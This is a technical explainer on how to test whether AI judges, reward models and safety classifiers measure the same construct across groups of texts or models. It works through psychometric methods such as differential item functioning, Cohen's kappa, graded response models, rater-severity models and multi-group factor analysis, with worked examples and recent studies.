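# Testing whether AI judges measure the same construct across different populations

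## What it means for a judge to measure the same thing in two populations

An AI judge is a model that scores text. Developers use the scores to compare and train language models, label data and filter out harmful content, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. A judge has measurement invariance if its scores mean the same thing whichever population the text comes from. An answer of a given quality then has the same chance of a high score whether it is written in Nigerian or American English, or by one family of models or another. Psychologists and educational testers developed the idea for exams and questionnaires, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI judges.

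These judges come in three kinds. A language model with a rubric is a general-purpose model given written scoring instructions. For example, in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave several commercial models a software bug report and an AI agent's proposed fix, and asked for a verdict of "resolved" or "not resolved". A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and outputs a single number for any new answer. OpenAI used such a model's scores to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A safety classifier sorts text into categories of harm. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels a prompt or a reply safe or unsafe.

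In each case, someone reads the score as a measure of a property that nobody can observe directly, such as helpfulness or hatefulness. Measurement theorists call that property a construct. In a statistical model, it becomes a variable called a latent trait, written θ (theta), which the model infers from scored elements called items. For example, in *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) study hate speech using a construct that runs from supportive speech through disrespect, insult and dehumanization to calls for genocide. Ten survey items, on matters such as respect, insult and violence, cover different parts of that range, and the answers together place a comment at one value of θ. A reward model has no rubric, but the test prompts can serve as items.

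A group, or population, is any set of texts, authors, users or models whose scores someone wants to compare with those of another set. It does not have to be a social group.

### The definition

Measurement invariance holds when

f(y | θ, group) = f(y | θ)

Here y is the score a judge assigns, or its set of scores on several items, θ is the text's actual level of the construct, and "group" is the population the text belongs to. The vertical bar means "given", and f is a probability distribution, which describes how often each possible score occurs. The left side is therefore the distribution of scores among texts from one group at one level of the construct, and the right side is the distribution among all texts at that level. The two must match for every group and at every level. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, take this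 formulation from the psychometrician Mellenbergh and stress that the grouping variable can be anything, including a person's mood or the passage of time.

The condition covers the whole distribution of scores, not only the average. Suppose good answers average 8 out of 10 in both groups, but the scores run from 7.5 to 8.5 in one group and from 5 to 10 in the other. A product that rejects everything under 7 will reject good answers only from the second group. In practice, researchers often settle for weaker levels of invariance, which constrain only some features of the scores. *Scale length does matter* explains that they can also test the full set of scores at once or test each item separately. An item that fails the item-level test shows differential item functioning (DIF).

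A judge that gives every text a 7 satisfies invariance perfectly but measures nothing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in seven judges of whether scientific claims overreach their evidence. At a matched setting, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that left the degree of overreach alone, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered the degree of overreach. So a judge needs to respond to the construct as well as ignore the group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) treats invariance as a necessary condition for comparing populations, and the textbook chapter *Test Bias* warns that even an unbiased test may be one that nobody should use.

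### Real differences and biased measurement

Groups can differ in the trait itself, which psychometricians call impact. Such a difference does not count against the instrument. *Measurement invariance of Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder symptom criteria*, a research review, explains why using the example of a weighing scale. Boys and girls may well differ in average weight, but the scale measures both the same way if a boy and a girl of the same weight get the same reading.

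Take a judge that scores answers from 0 to 10 and gives texts from group A a mean of 7.0 and texts from group B a mean of 6.2. The gap of 0.8 could reflect worse texts, a harsher judge or some of each. To find out, the developer asks experts to rate the same texts, without the judge's scores in view, and then compares the judge's scores among texts that the experts rate equally good. Invented figures show how the gap might come apart:

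| Experts' rating | Judge's mean, group A | Judge's mean, group B | Share of A's texts | Share of B's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.0 | 4.5 | 30% | 40% |
| Fair | 7.0 | 6.5 | 40% | 35% |
| Good | 9.0 | 8.5 | 30% | 25% |
| All texts | 7.0 | 6.2 | 100% | 100% |

Group B has more weak texts and fewer good ones. If the judge had scored B's texts as it scored A's at each level, B's mean would have been 6.7, so 0.3 points of the gap are impact. The other 0.5 points remain among texts of equal quality. Only that remainder is evidence of bias, and it isn't proof, because the experts may be prejudiced or make errors.

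Equal means don't prove that the judge treats the two groups alike either. If the judge stays the same but B's texts are 25% weak, 25% fair and 50% good, B's mean rises to 7.0, the same as A's. The judge still takes half a point off every text from B because it comes from B, but it would look unbiased to anyone comparing only the group averages.

*Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Methods for Factorial Invariance with Latent Distribution Heterogeneity* contrasts two cases from ordinary testing. If mathematics students beat psychology students on a mathematics test, it is probably because they know more mathematics. If women do worse than men on a verbal analogy that mentions the American football player Joe Montana, the item may be measuring knowledge of football, which is unrelated to verbal ability. A rubric criterion that rewards "relevant examples" could penalize a population in the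 same way if the judge recognizes only the examples familiar in one country.

An experimenter can sometimes do without experts by holding quality fixed. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changed only the author label on a document. Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival company's model. Because the text was identical, the whole difference is bias. On a text about Cournot, Gemini's bias was in the opposite direction, at −0.28, so an average over judges and documents could be near zero and hide both biases.

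### Why accuracy and agreement do not answer the question

Developers usually validate a judge by checking it against human labels. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, classify this as convergent validity, meaning that one measure of a construct correlates with another. They object that the human labels may be poor measures too. The objection is fair, but relying on a single accuracy or agreement figure would still be a problem even if the labels were flawless.

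A hypothetical safety classifier labels 1,000 texts from each of two groups, and 500 texts in each group are harmful. In group A, it catches every harmful text but wrongly flags 100 harmless ones. In group B, it flags no harmless texts but misses 100 harmful ones. Its accuracy is 90% in both groups, yet it flags 60% of A's texts and 40% of B's, when the true rate is 50% in both. Accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it counts wrongly flagged texts and missed harmful texts equally.

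Li found errors of this kind in real data. Experts had labelled 1,106 attempts at web tasks by four AI agents as successes or failures, and 15 automatic evaluators had scored the same attempts. All 15 accepted failures by the weakest agent, Llama 3.3 70B, less often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 6.7 percentage points on average. All 15 accepted failures by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often, by 5.0 points. The evidence is stronger for Llama because the statistical interval excludes zero for 12 evaluators, compared with only 7 for Claude.

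The algebra in Li's paper also shows why the direction of errors can matter more than their number. Let J be the rate at which a judge accepts true successes minus the rate at which it accepts failures. If both rates are the same in two groups, the judged difference between the groups equals J times the true difference. A judge that accepts 80% of successes and 30% of failures has a J of 0.5, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as 5, on average, and with the right sign. If the rates differ between the groups, the judged difference gains an extra term:

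δ = ΔTPR × p + ΔFPR × (1 − p)

ΔTPR is the difference between the groups in the rate of accepting true positives, ΔFPR is the difference in the rate of accepting false ones, and p is the share of true positives in the first group in the subtraction. For the safety classifier above, taking A minus B, δ is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 20 points, which equals the false gap it produced between two equally harmful groups. A judge whose error rates differ between groups can rank them in the wrong order, even if it is more accurate than a mediocre judge that has the same error rates in both and so ranks them correctly.

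A high correlation with a trusted ranking is weak evidence that a judge measures the same thing in two populations. In the same paper, three judges ranked 35 coding agents much as software tests did, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. But when the developers of one agent moved it to a new setup with higher reasoning effort, the share of problems it solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests and rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges. Correlation also stays the same when a judge raises or lowers every score by a constant amount. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve AI judges of essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and found that their strictness spanned 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Two judges can therefore rank essays identically and still disagree on who passes. Similarly, a judge that is stricter with one group of writers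 can rank the essays within each group correctly and still hold the groups to different passing standards.

Raw agreement has a further defect, which is that some of it comes from chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how much this matters with 21 judges from nine providers, three English-language benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. They compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa:

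κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between pairs of answers with expert votes, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them by kappa, agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511. The average gap fell to 23.7 points on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench, so it depends heavily on the benchmark's labels.

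Chance agreement cannot explain all of the MT-Bench gap, though. With three equally common labels (first answer better, second better, tie), raw agreement of 84.9% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties, and disagreement over ties probably explains much of the remaining gap. The advice to report kappa still applies.

Consistency was no better a guide. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, almost always repeated its own verdicts (a reliability of 0.992), but its choices between two answers were 19 points away from an even split between the first and second positions, even though the experimenters showed each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues recommend a five-step protocol for validating judges, but none of the steps compares groups of authors, languages or dialects.

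Correcting for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the others, as "safe" often is. If two judges each label 95% of texts safe at random, they will agree on about 90% of the texts but have a kappa of zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports this pattern among real safety judges working in several languages, with high raw agreement but chance-corrected agreement near zero and sometimes below it.

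However, kappa can miss differences between groups. In the safety classifier example, it is 0.8 for group A, group B and both together. Calculating it for each group is still useful because it can reveal large differences in the amount of error. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many language communities, individual AI judges agreed with human raters on whether an answer was correct at a kappa of about 0.8, but agreement ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. The low figure for Swahili could mean that the judges are too strict, too lenient or erratic, and each problem needs a different remedy. Adding a second judge may not help much, since the judges in that study shared about two-thirds of their errors.

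A judge can reach high agreement with humans by relying on the wrong features. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that uses only surface features of the answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore earn a respectable score there by attending to form, which tends to differ between dialects, languages and families of models.

### Where the method comes from

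The method grew out of disputes over the fairness of tests. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) begins its history with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which brought public scrutiny to tests for schools and jobs. Soon afterwards, T. Anne Cleary defined a test as biased against a group if it consistently predicted that group's later results too high or too low. In 1971, Robert Thorndike argued that fairness depends on the inferences people draw from scores, not on a comparison of group means. In 1979, Janice Scheuneman introduced a way to compare groups on single test questions among people of equal ability. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to Scheuneman's method in machine learning in 2018.

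Researchers first applied psychometric models to AI in benchmarking, where language models are the test-takers. In this line of work, Sühr and colleagues ask whether a personality test written for humans measures the same trait in a language model. They also point out that research on algorithmic fairness treats the model as the instrument and people as the subjects, while benchmarking reverses these roles. When a model acts as a judge, it is the instrument again. In February 2026, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applied a psychometric model to judges, checking whether their measurements stayed consistent across variants of the prompt before comparing them with humans. By August, Sachdeva and Boudol had placed nine language models on a scale calibrated by human raters and tested whether the models' severity changed with the identity of the people a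 comment was about.

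## Choosing the items, the groups and the reference measure

An invariance test starts from a table of scores, which *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls a response matrix. Each row is a subject (the thing being measured), each column is an item, and each cell holds a score. Truong and Koyejo regard the choice of subject as the key design decision. A judge's scores can describe the texts or the models that wrote them, and the choice of items and groups depends on which the developer wants to measure.

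| Design | What θ stands for | Items | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge scores texts on rubric criteria | The quality of each text | The criteria, such as grammar or argument | Texts in different dialects or languages, or by different kinds of author |
| A judge scores models' answers to test prompts | A property of each model, such as the helpfulness of its answers | The prompts | Families of models, or older and newer models |
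| One judge scores texts under several wordings of its instructions | The quality of each text, according to that judge | The wordings | Texts in different dialects or languages, or by different kinds of author |

*LLM Judges as Raters* uses the first design, with 977 Brazilian essays as subjects and the exam's five official competencies as items. Testing models on prompts suits reward models, which have no rubric, but this design often has few subjects. The response matrix for WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, has 812 items but only 14 rows, so a comparison of two model families would have about seven systems in each. Each row is also a model combined with a scaffold, the software through which it plans and uses tools, so a gap between families may come from the scaffolds. Scores can also be missing. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, older models attempted only the earlier problems,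 so a fair comparison of old and new models has to start from the problems that both attempted.

### Getting several items from a judge that returns one number

If the judge gives each text only one score, a developer can't tell whether a group's lower scores come from a harsher judge or worse texts. Using several items helps because bias often affects some more than others. If group B trails group A by 0.2 points on four items and by 1.5 on "clarity", the clarity item needs a closer look. But if the judge penalizes B equally on every item, the result looks exactly like a real difference in quality, and adding items won't reveal the bias.

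The most direct way to get more items is to split the rubric and ask for a score on each criterion. This assumes that the criteria reflect one trait and that the judge scores each on its own merits. But a judge's overall impression often influences every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers to the 500 queries in Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. Five scores that correlate this strongly look very consistent, but they provide little more information than one score.

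Some of that correlation is legitimate, since a well-argued essay is often well written too. Scoring each criterion in a separate call can remove part of the rest. This halved the halo in *LLM Judges as Raters*, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its main method for this reason. But when Feuer and colleagues scored the criteria separately, the raw scores changed dramatically and the ranking of models did not, so they concluded that joint scoring had not caused the failures. A developer should therefore check the correlations between criteria even after separating the calls.

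Using several judges as items also works for reward models. It assumes that the judges make their errors independently once θ is fixed, and they don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of judges:

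n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, n_eff is 2.18, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten open-weight judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. This matters for invariance because the usual statistical models assume that items are related only through θ. If all the judges mark down the same dialect, the analysis will record the shared penalty as lower quality.

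Developers can also keep one judge and vary the wording of its instructions. They then have to assume that the judge scores the same construct under every wording. Replacing "evaluate" with "assess" is probably safe, but rearranging the rubric may not be. Repeating an identical prompt is no substitute, since *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but no more accurate. The scores also all come from the same model, so they are likely to share its biases.

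### The graded response model

Junhyuk Choi, Sohhyung Park and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat each wording of the judge's instructions as an item. They gave each judge its original instructions and three altered versions: one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They then fitted a graded response model, which psychometricians use for ordered ratings such as 1 to 5.

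The model assumes that a text first produces a continuous impression, equal to its quality θ plus random noise. A parameter called discrimination, α, determines how much noise there is: the higher α is, the more sharply the wording separates good texts from bad ones. Thresholds, β, then divide the range of impressions into ratings. A text gets a 4 if its impression lies between the threshold for a 4 and the threshold for a 5. Because the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability of a rating of k or higher is

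P(Y ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

The probability of a score of exactly k is the probability of k or higher minus the probability of k + 1 or higher. For example, suppose a text has a θ of 0.5, and a wording has an α of 2 and thresholds of 0 for a 4 and 1 for a 5. The text has a 73% chance of at least a 4 and a 27% chance of a 5, so its chance of exactly a 4 is 46%. If a typo in the instructions raised the threshold for a 4 to 0.5, the chance of at least a 4 would fall to 50%, even though the text is the same.

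All four wordings share one θ for each text, but each has its own α and β. Since θ has no natural zero or unit, Choi and colleagues assume that it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumption is harmless within one sample but would be misleading in a comparison of groups. If a developer fitted the model separately to two dialects, both would have an average θ near zero, however much they really differed. To put them on one scale, the developer needs anchor items, which work identically in both groups.

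Choi and colleagues diagnose a judge in two phases. Phase one needs no human labels and asks whether the judge is consistent, using two statistics:

- **Prompt consistency (C_V)** starts from the variance of θ among texts with the same rating, averaged over the ratings. C_V is the standard deviation of that figure across the four wordings divided by its mean, and it should be no higher than 0.10.
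- **Marginal reliability (ρ)** is the share of the variation in estimated θ that reflects differences between texts, not uncertainty in the estimates. It should be at least 0.70.

A change in severity can leave C_V unchanged. Suppose a judge gives only ratings from 2 to 5, and a new wording lowers every rating by one point. Texts that shared a rating before still share one, so C_V stays the same. A developer who cares about severity also has to compare the thresholds.

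Phase two compares the judge with human raters using two statistics. The first is a ratio: the difference in θ between texts given the judge's highest rating and texts given its lowest, divided by the same difference for humans. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the judge's and the humans' distributions of θ. Choi and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 with a large Wasserstein distance as a sign that the judge is systematically lenient or strict. This interpretation is doubtful because the model centers θ near zero for both judge and humans, so a uniform difference in severity should appear in the thresholds rather than in θ.

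The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on news summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and images. None passed phase one on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but failed on coherence, with a C_V of 0.29. All seven models had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether a line of dialogue was understandable, a yes-or-no criterion. Image judges had a ρ of 0.80 or above but a C_V anywhere from 0.16 to 1.32, which means their estimates were precise but small changes in the instructions altered how they used the scale.

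Some of these faults can be fixed. More detailed instructions usually lowered C_V in the dialogue task, and switching from a three-point scale to a five-point one raised ρ. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average ρ over the three graded criteria rose from 0.81 to 0.92. A seven-point scale gave no consistent further gain.

In phase two, nearly all the ratios were above 1, and GPT-4o's reached 4.40 for the visual quality of edited images. On text, the judges' θ rose with the human scores, so Choi and colleagues attribute the high ratios to a calibration mismatch, in which judge and humans measure the same construct on different scales. Their conference slides recommend rescaling the judge's scores in that case. On images, θ sometimes leveled off or fell as human scores rose, and the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. They call this a validity gap, which rescaling can't fix because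 the judge may be measuring something else. However, the correlations on text were only 0.2 to 0.5, which is weak evidence that judge and humans measure the same construct there.

Choi and colleagues used only English text in their experiments, did not compare populations, and left DIF analysis to future work. Phase one is still a sensible first step, because a judge whose scores change with a typo will produce unstable comparisons between groups.

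### Matched texts and natural samples

The developer also needs texts from each group. A natural sample consists of texts that people wrote themselves, such as essays by monolingual and multilingual students. It reflects all the ways the groups differ in practice, including real differences in quality, so the developer needs a reference measure to separate bias from impact. The group labels may also be too crude. *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) warns that broad demographic categories can misrepresent the varied backgrounds of multilingual students.

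Matched texts express the same content in two versions, such as an answer in standard English and a rewrite in another dialect. Experiments on reward models and dialect use this design. If the rewrite preserves quality, any systematic difference in scores is bias. The developer may need experts to check the rewrites, because a judge may be right to give an awkward one a lower score. Matched texts also test only the features that the experimenter changed, so they would not show whether a judge penalizes the examples a community tends to choose or the way its writers organize an argument.

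Meng and colleagues presented a matched design at AIME-Con, a 2025 conference on AI in educational measurement. They took 5,875 essays by students in grades 7 to 10 and asked GPT-4o to grade the content from 0 to 100, ignoring language errors. They then used an algorithm to insert four kinds of variation that are irrelevant to content:

- spelling errors
- Spanish nouns, such as "Tierra" for "Earth"
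- cognates, such as "océano" for "ocean"
- mixed phrases, such as "en la Earth"

The algorithm altered 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the eligible words or phrases, and GPT-4o graded the results.

GPT-4o also graded each original essay a second time, to show how much scores vary when the text stays the same. This baseline matters most for weak essays. An essay with an unusually low first score will probably score higher the next time by chance, and the rise could hide a penalty. Meng and colleagues therefore split the essays into four bands by first score and compared altered essays with the baseline for their own band, using the average, spread and skew of the score changes.

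In the top three bands, altered essays lost more marks than the baseline predicted. In the lowest band, essays with Spanish elements still gained marks on average, but less than expected by chance. The spread was wider than in the baseline in every condition but one. Some individual changes were large. Among weak essays with 40% of the eligible words replaced by cognates, one rose from 15 to 60 out of 100 and another fell from 45 to 0.

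Spelling errors had the largest effect, but comparing them with Spanish nouns isn't fair. Any word can be misspelled and only nouns can be replaced with Spanish nouns, so the same percentage means more changes for spelling. GPT-4o also graded each altered essay only once. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that people may question whether the inserted variation is authentic, and bilingual writers do not switch languages at random words. The results are good evidence that irrelevant features change GPT-4o's grades, but weak evidence about how large the effect would be for real multilingual students. A natural sample is better for estimating the size of that effect, if the developer has a sound reference measure.

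### When human labels are the reference

The usual reference measure is a set of human ratings, but these can be biased too. If the raters and the judge both take half a point off group B's texts, the judge will appear invariant. If only the raters do so, an unbiased judge will appear to favor B.

Agreement among the raters does not rule this out. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, point out that raters can be highly consistent while sharing a bias. They recommend the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the severity of each rater separately from the level of the thing rated:

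ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − D − C − F_k

P_k is the probability of a rating of k, D is the difficulty of the item, C is the rater's severity, and F_k is the difficulty of moving up from a rating of k − 1 to k. A rater who is one unit more severe than another has 2.7 times lower odds of giving the same text the higher of two neighboring ratings. Niu and colleagues illustrate the method with DICES, a dataset of AI safety ratings. They report that it shows differences in severity and faults in the rating scale that conventional reliability statistics may not.

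Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend the same model for the human ratings that developers use to train and test AI. Besides severity, they discuss centrality, a rater's tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. These corrections depend on overlap between raters. If one set of raters sees only group A's texts and another sees only group B's, the model can't separate rater severity from text quality. It also estimates each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so a bias against B that they all share remains in θ.

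Some conclusions hold even when the reference measure is poor. Each Brazilian essay in *LLM Judges as Raters* had one human score, with no record of who gave it. In the severity analysis, the author, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, used those scores only to set the zero point of the scale. Replacing them with the average of the AI judges left the 219-point spread between the judges unchanged. The data therefore support the claim that one judge is stricter than another, but any claim that a judge is too strict depends on the quality of the human scores.

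Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of the human ratings used to train models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) do not express a preference at all. They distinguish four cases: a rater may have no opinion but answer anyway, may construct one on the spot from whatever seems salient, may misread the task or use a faulty instrument, or may hold a genuine preference.

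Their evidence comes from people who rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of the pairs of repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and zero to a similar request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent pairs with identical content in PRISM and attributed 57% to the absence of an opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. These are shares of the inconsistent pairs, so they don't show how common such responses are among all ratings.

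Inconsistency also affected the overall results. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors do not simply cancel out. But this doesn't prove that the consistent annotators are right, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will also look very consistent. Filtering on consistency may therefore favor severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

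Two other objections are that the raters were careless and that a better statistical model of noise could account for the errors. Ghafouri and colleagues reply to the first that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. On the second, they accept that richer noise models are available but argue that a missing opinion needs different treatment from an unstable one.

Their most important point for invariance is that perfectly consistent raters can still interpret a criterion differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could give the same ratings every time, so repeating the questions would not reveal the difference. If these interpretations differ between populations, the human labels lack invariance. Detecting this requires DIF analysis, factor analysis across groups or interviews about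 how raters understood the criterion.

Texts written to have a known level of the construct avoid some of these problems. A developer can take an accurate answer, make versions with one, two or three factual errors, and do the same in each language or dialect. The developer then knows how the versions rank on accuracy without relying on anyone's opinion. Helpfulness is harder to control this way, so the developer still needs human raters for constructs like it. Raters from every population should score an overlapping set of texts, score some of them twice, and explain how they interpreted the criterion.

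## Testing the whole scale with multi-group factor analysis

Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis tests all of a judge's criteria together. The developer writes down a model of how the scores depend on the trait, fits it to two or more groups at once, and checks whether the same parameters can describe every group. Karl Jöreskog introduced the method in 1971. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) calls it the predominant tool for this kind of test.

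For each criterion in each group, the model is

x = ν + λθ + ε

Here x is the score a text receives on the criterion. The intercept, ν (nu), is the expected score when the trait, θ (theta), is zero. The loading, λ (lambda), is how much the expected score rises when θ rises by one unit. The residual, ε (epsilon), covers everything else that affects the score and averages zero.

An invented judge scores answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and style. The loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and all four intercepts are 3.8. In both groups, θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the groups are equally good. An average answer should get 3.8 on every criterion, and an answer one unit better should get 4.7, 4.6, 4.5 and 4.4.

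Researchers can't observe θ, so they test what the model implies about the scores. If a single trait explains why the criteria rise and fall together, the covariance between any two criteria equals the product of their loadings times the variance of θ. For accuracy and completeness, that is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.72. With four criteria, four loadings have to reproduce six covariances, which may not be possible. With only three criteria, three loadings have to reproduce three covariances, and they can nearly always do so perfectly. A developer therefore needs at least four criteria to test whether the one-trait model is wrong.

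### The four levels

Researchers start with a loose model and add constraints in a fixed order. Each level keeps the constraints of the level before it.

| Level | What is held equal across groups | What it allows a developer to compare | What failure could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect which trait | Nothing yet | Style scores follow a separate trait in one group |
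| Metric | Loadings | How strongly quality is related to other variables | Style scores hardly respond to quality in one group |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average quality | Equally good answers get lower clarity scores in one group |
| Strict | Residual variances | Average quality, from equally noisy scores | Scores for equally good answers vary more in one group |

At the configural level, the developer fits the same factor structure to every group but lets all the parameter values differ. Leitgöb and colleagues ask for an acceptable fit in each group and standardized loadings above roughly 0.3 to 0.4. A judge could fail if it treats grammar as a sign of quality in essays by native speakers but scores it almost independently of other traits in essays by language learners. "Quality" would then be made up of different traits in the two groups, so there would be no common scale for comparing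 them.

Metric invariance also requires the loadings to be equal across groups. Suppose the loading for style is 0.6 in group A but 0.1 in group B. The average of the four scores then rises by 0.75 points per unit of quality in A and by 0.625 in B. If a new training method improved the answers in both groups by one unit, the judge's scores would show a smaller gain for B. The group averages are still both 3.8, because the judge overrates B's weak answers by as much as it underrates B's strong ones. The problem does appear in the covariances, such as the one between accuracy and style, which is 0.54 in A and 0.09 in B.

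Equal loadings also put θ in the same units in both groups. When the loadings can differ, researchers can't tell whether a group has more varied quality or larger loadings, so they fix the variance of θ at 1 in both groups. Once they hold the loadings equal, they can estimate B's variance relative to A's. They can then compare covariances and unstandardized regression coefficients, for example to see whether quality increases with answer length at the same rate in both groups.

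Comparing average quality requires scalar invariance, which means equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. With the original loadings, if the judge's intercept for clarity is 3.2 in group B instead of 3.8, B's average score falls to 3.65, which creates a false gap of 0.15. At 0.75 points per unit of θ, B's answers look a fifth of a standard deviation worse than A's, although they are equally good.

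The test can detect this because a real drop in quality would lower all four scores in proportion to their loadings, accuracy the most and style the least, whereas here only clarity has fallen. The test would not detect a judge that lowered all four scores in those proportions. If the developer ignores the failed test and forces the intercepts to be equal, the estimate of B's average quality is a compromise between the four criteria. A simple least-squares fit gives −0.18, when the correct value is zero.

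Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies skip this level because it makes no difference to comparisons of group means. *An essay on measurement and factorial invariance* requires strict invariance for most applications that aim at fairness and equity. Which view applies to an AI judge depends on whether it is used to compare averages, as on a leaderboard, or to make a decision about each text, as in a safety filter or an essay grader.

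### Comparing individual texts

A developer who runs a filter wants to know whether two texts with the same score are equally good. Scalar invariance guarantees something else, namely that two equally good texts have the same expected score. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that the guarantee does not work in reverse. If scalar invariance holds, the expected trait level of a text, given its total score, is

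E(θ | score) = κ(1 − ω) + ωC

C is the total score converted into units of θ, and κ (kappa, unrelated to Cohen's kappa) is the group's average θ. The coefficient ω (omega) is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the trait. The formula moves each text's score towards its group's average, and moves it further when the scores are noisier.

In the four-criterion example, suppose each criterion has a residual variance of 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B. The trait contributes 9 to the variance of the total score in both groups, and the residuals contribute 1 in A and 4 in B. Omega is therefore 0.90 in A and 0.69 in B. An answer with an average score of 4.55 has a C of 1, so its expected θ is 0.90 in A and 0.69 in B. Among low-scoring answers the difference reverses, so an answer from B is probably better than one from A with the same score.

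Strict invariance does not fully solve the problem, because real differences in average quality between the groups also matter. If ω is 0.8 in both groups and B's average quality is 0.5 lower, an answer from B has an expected θ 0.1 lower than an answer from A with the same score. This gap arises even though the judge scores both groups in the same way. More reliable scores reduce the gap, which disappears when ω reaches 1.

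Sočan's real-data example suggests that the effect is often modest. On a ten-item resilience questionnaire, people with more education averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher and had a lower ω (0.79 against 0.84). The resulting bias exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, Sočan's tentative limit for a negligible effect, only for people who scored 12 or less out of 40. However, a safety filter may work mainly with extreme scores, where differences in ω have the most effect.

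### Deciding whether a step has failed

Every added constraint makes the model fit a little worse, so the developer must decide how much worse is too much. The traditional method uses the chi-square statistic (χ²), which measures the discrepancy between the means and covariances in the data and those the model implies. The developer subtracts the looser model's χ² from the stricter model's and compares the result with the difference expected by chance.

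The comparison depends on the degrees of freedom (df), which count the constraints. In the example, the metric step sets four loadings equal across the groups but frees B's trait variance, so it adds three df. If the loadings really are equal, the chi-square difference should exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time.

This test's weakness is that χ² grows with sample size. A small misfit that adds 2 points to the χ² difference with 500 texts adds about 40 with 10,000. This matters more for AI judges than for questionnaires because a judge can score tens of thousands of texts cheaply. With that much data, the test will reject invariance over differences too small to affect any decision.

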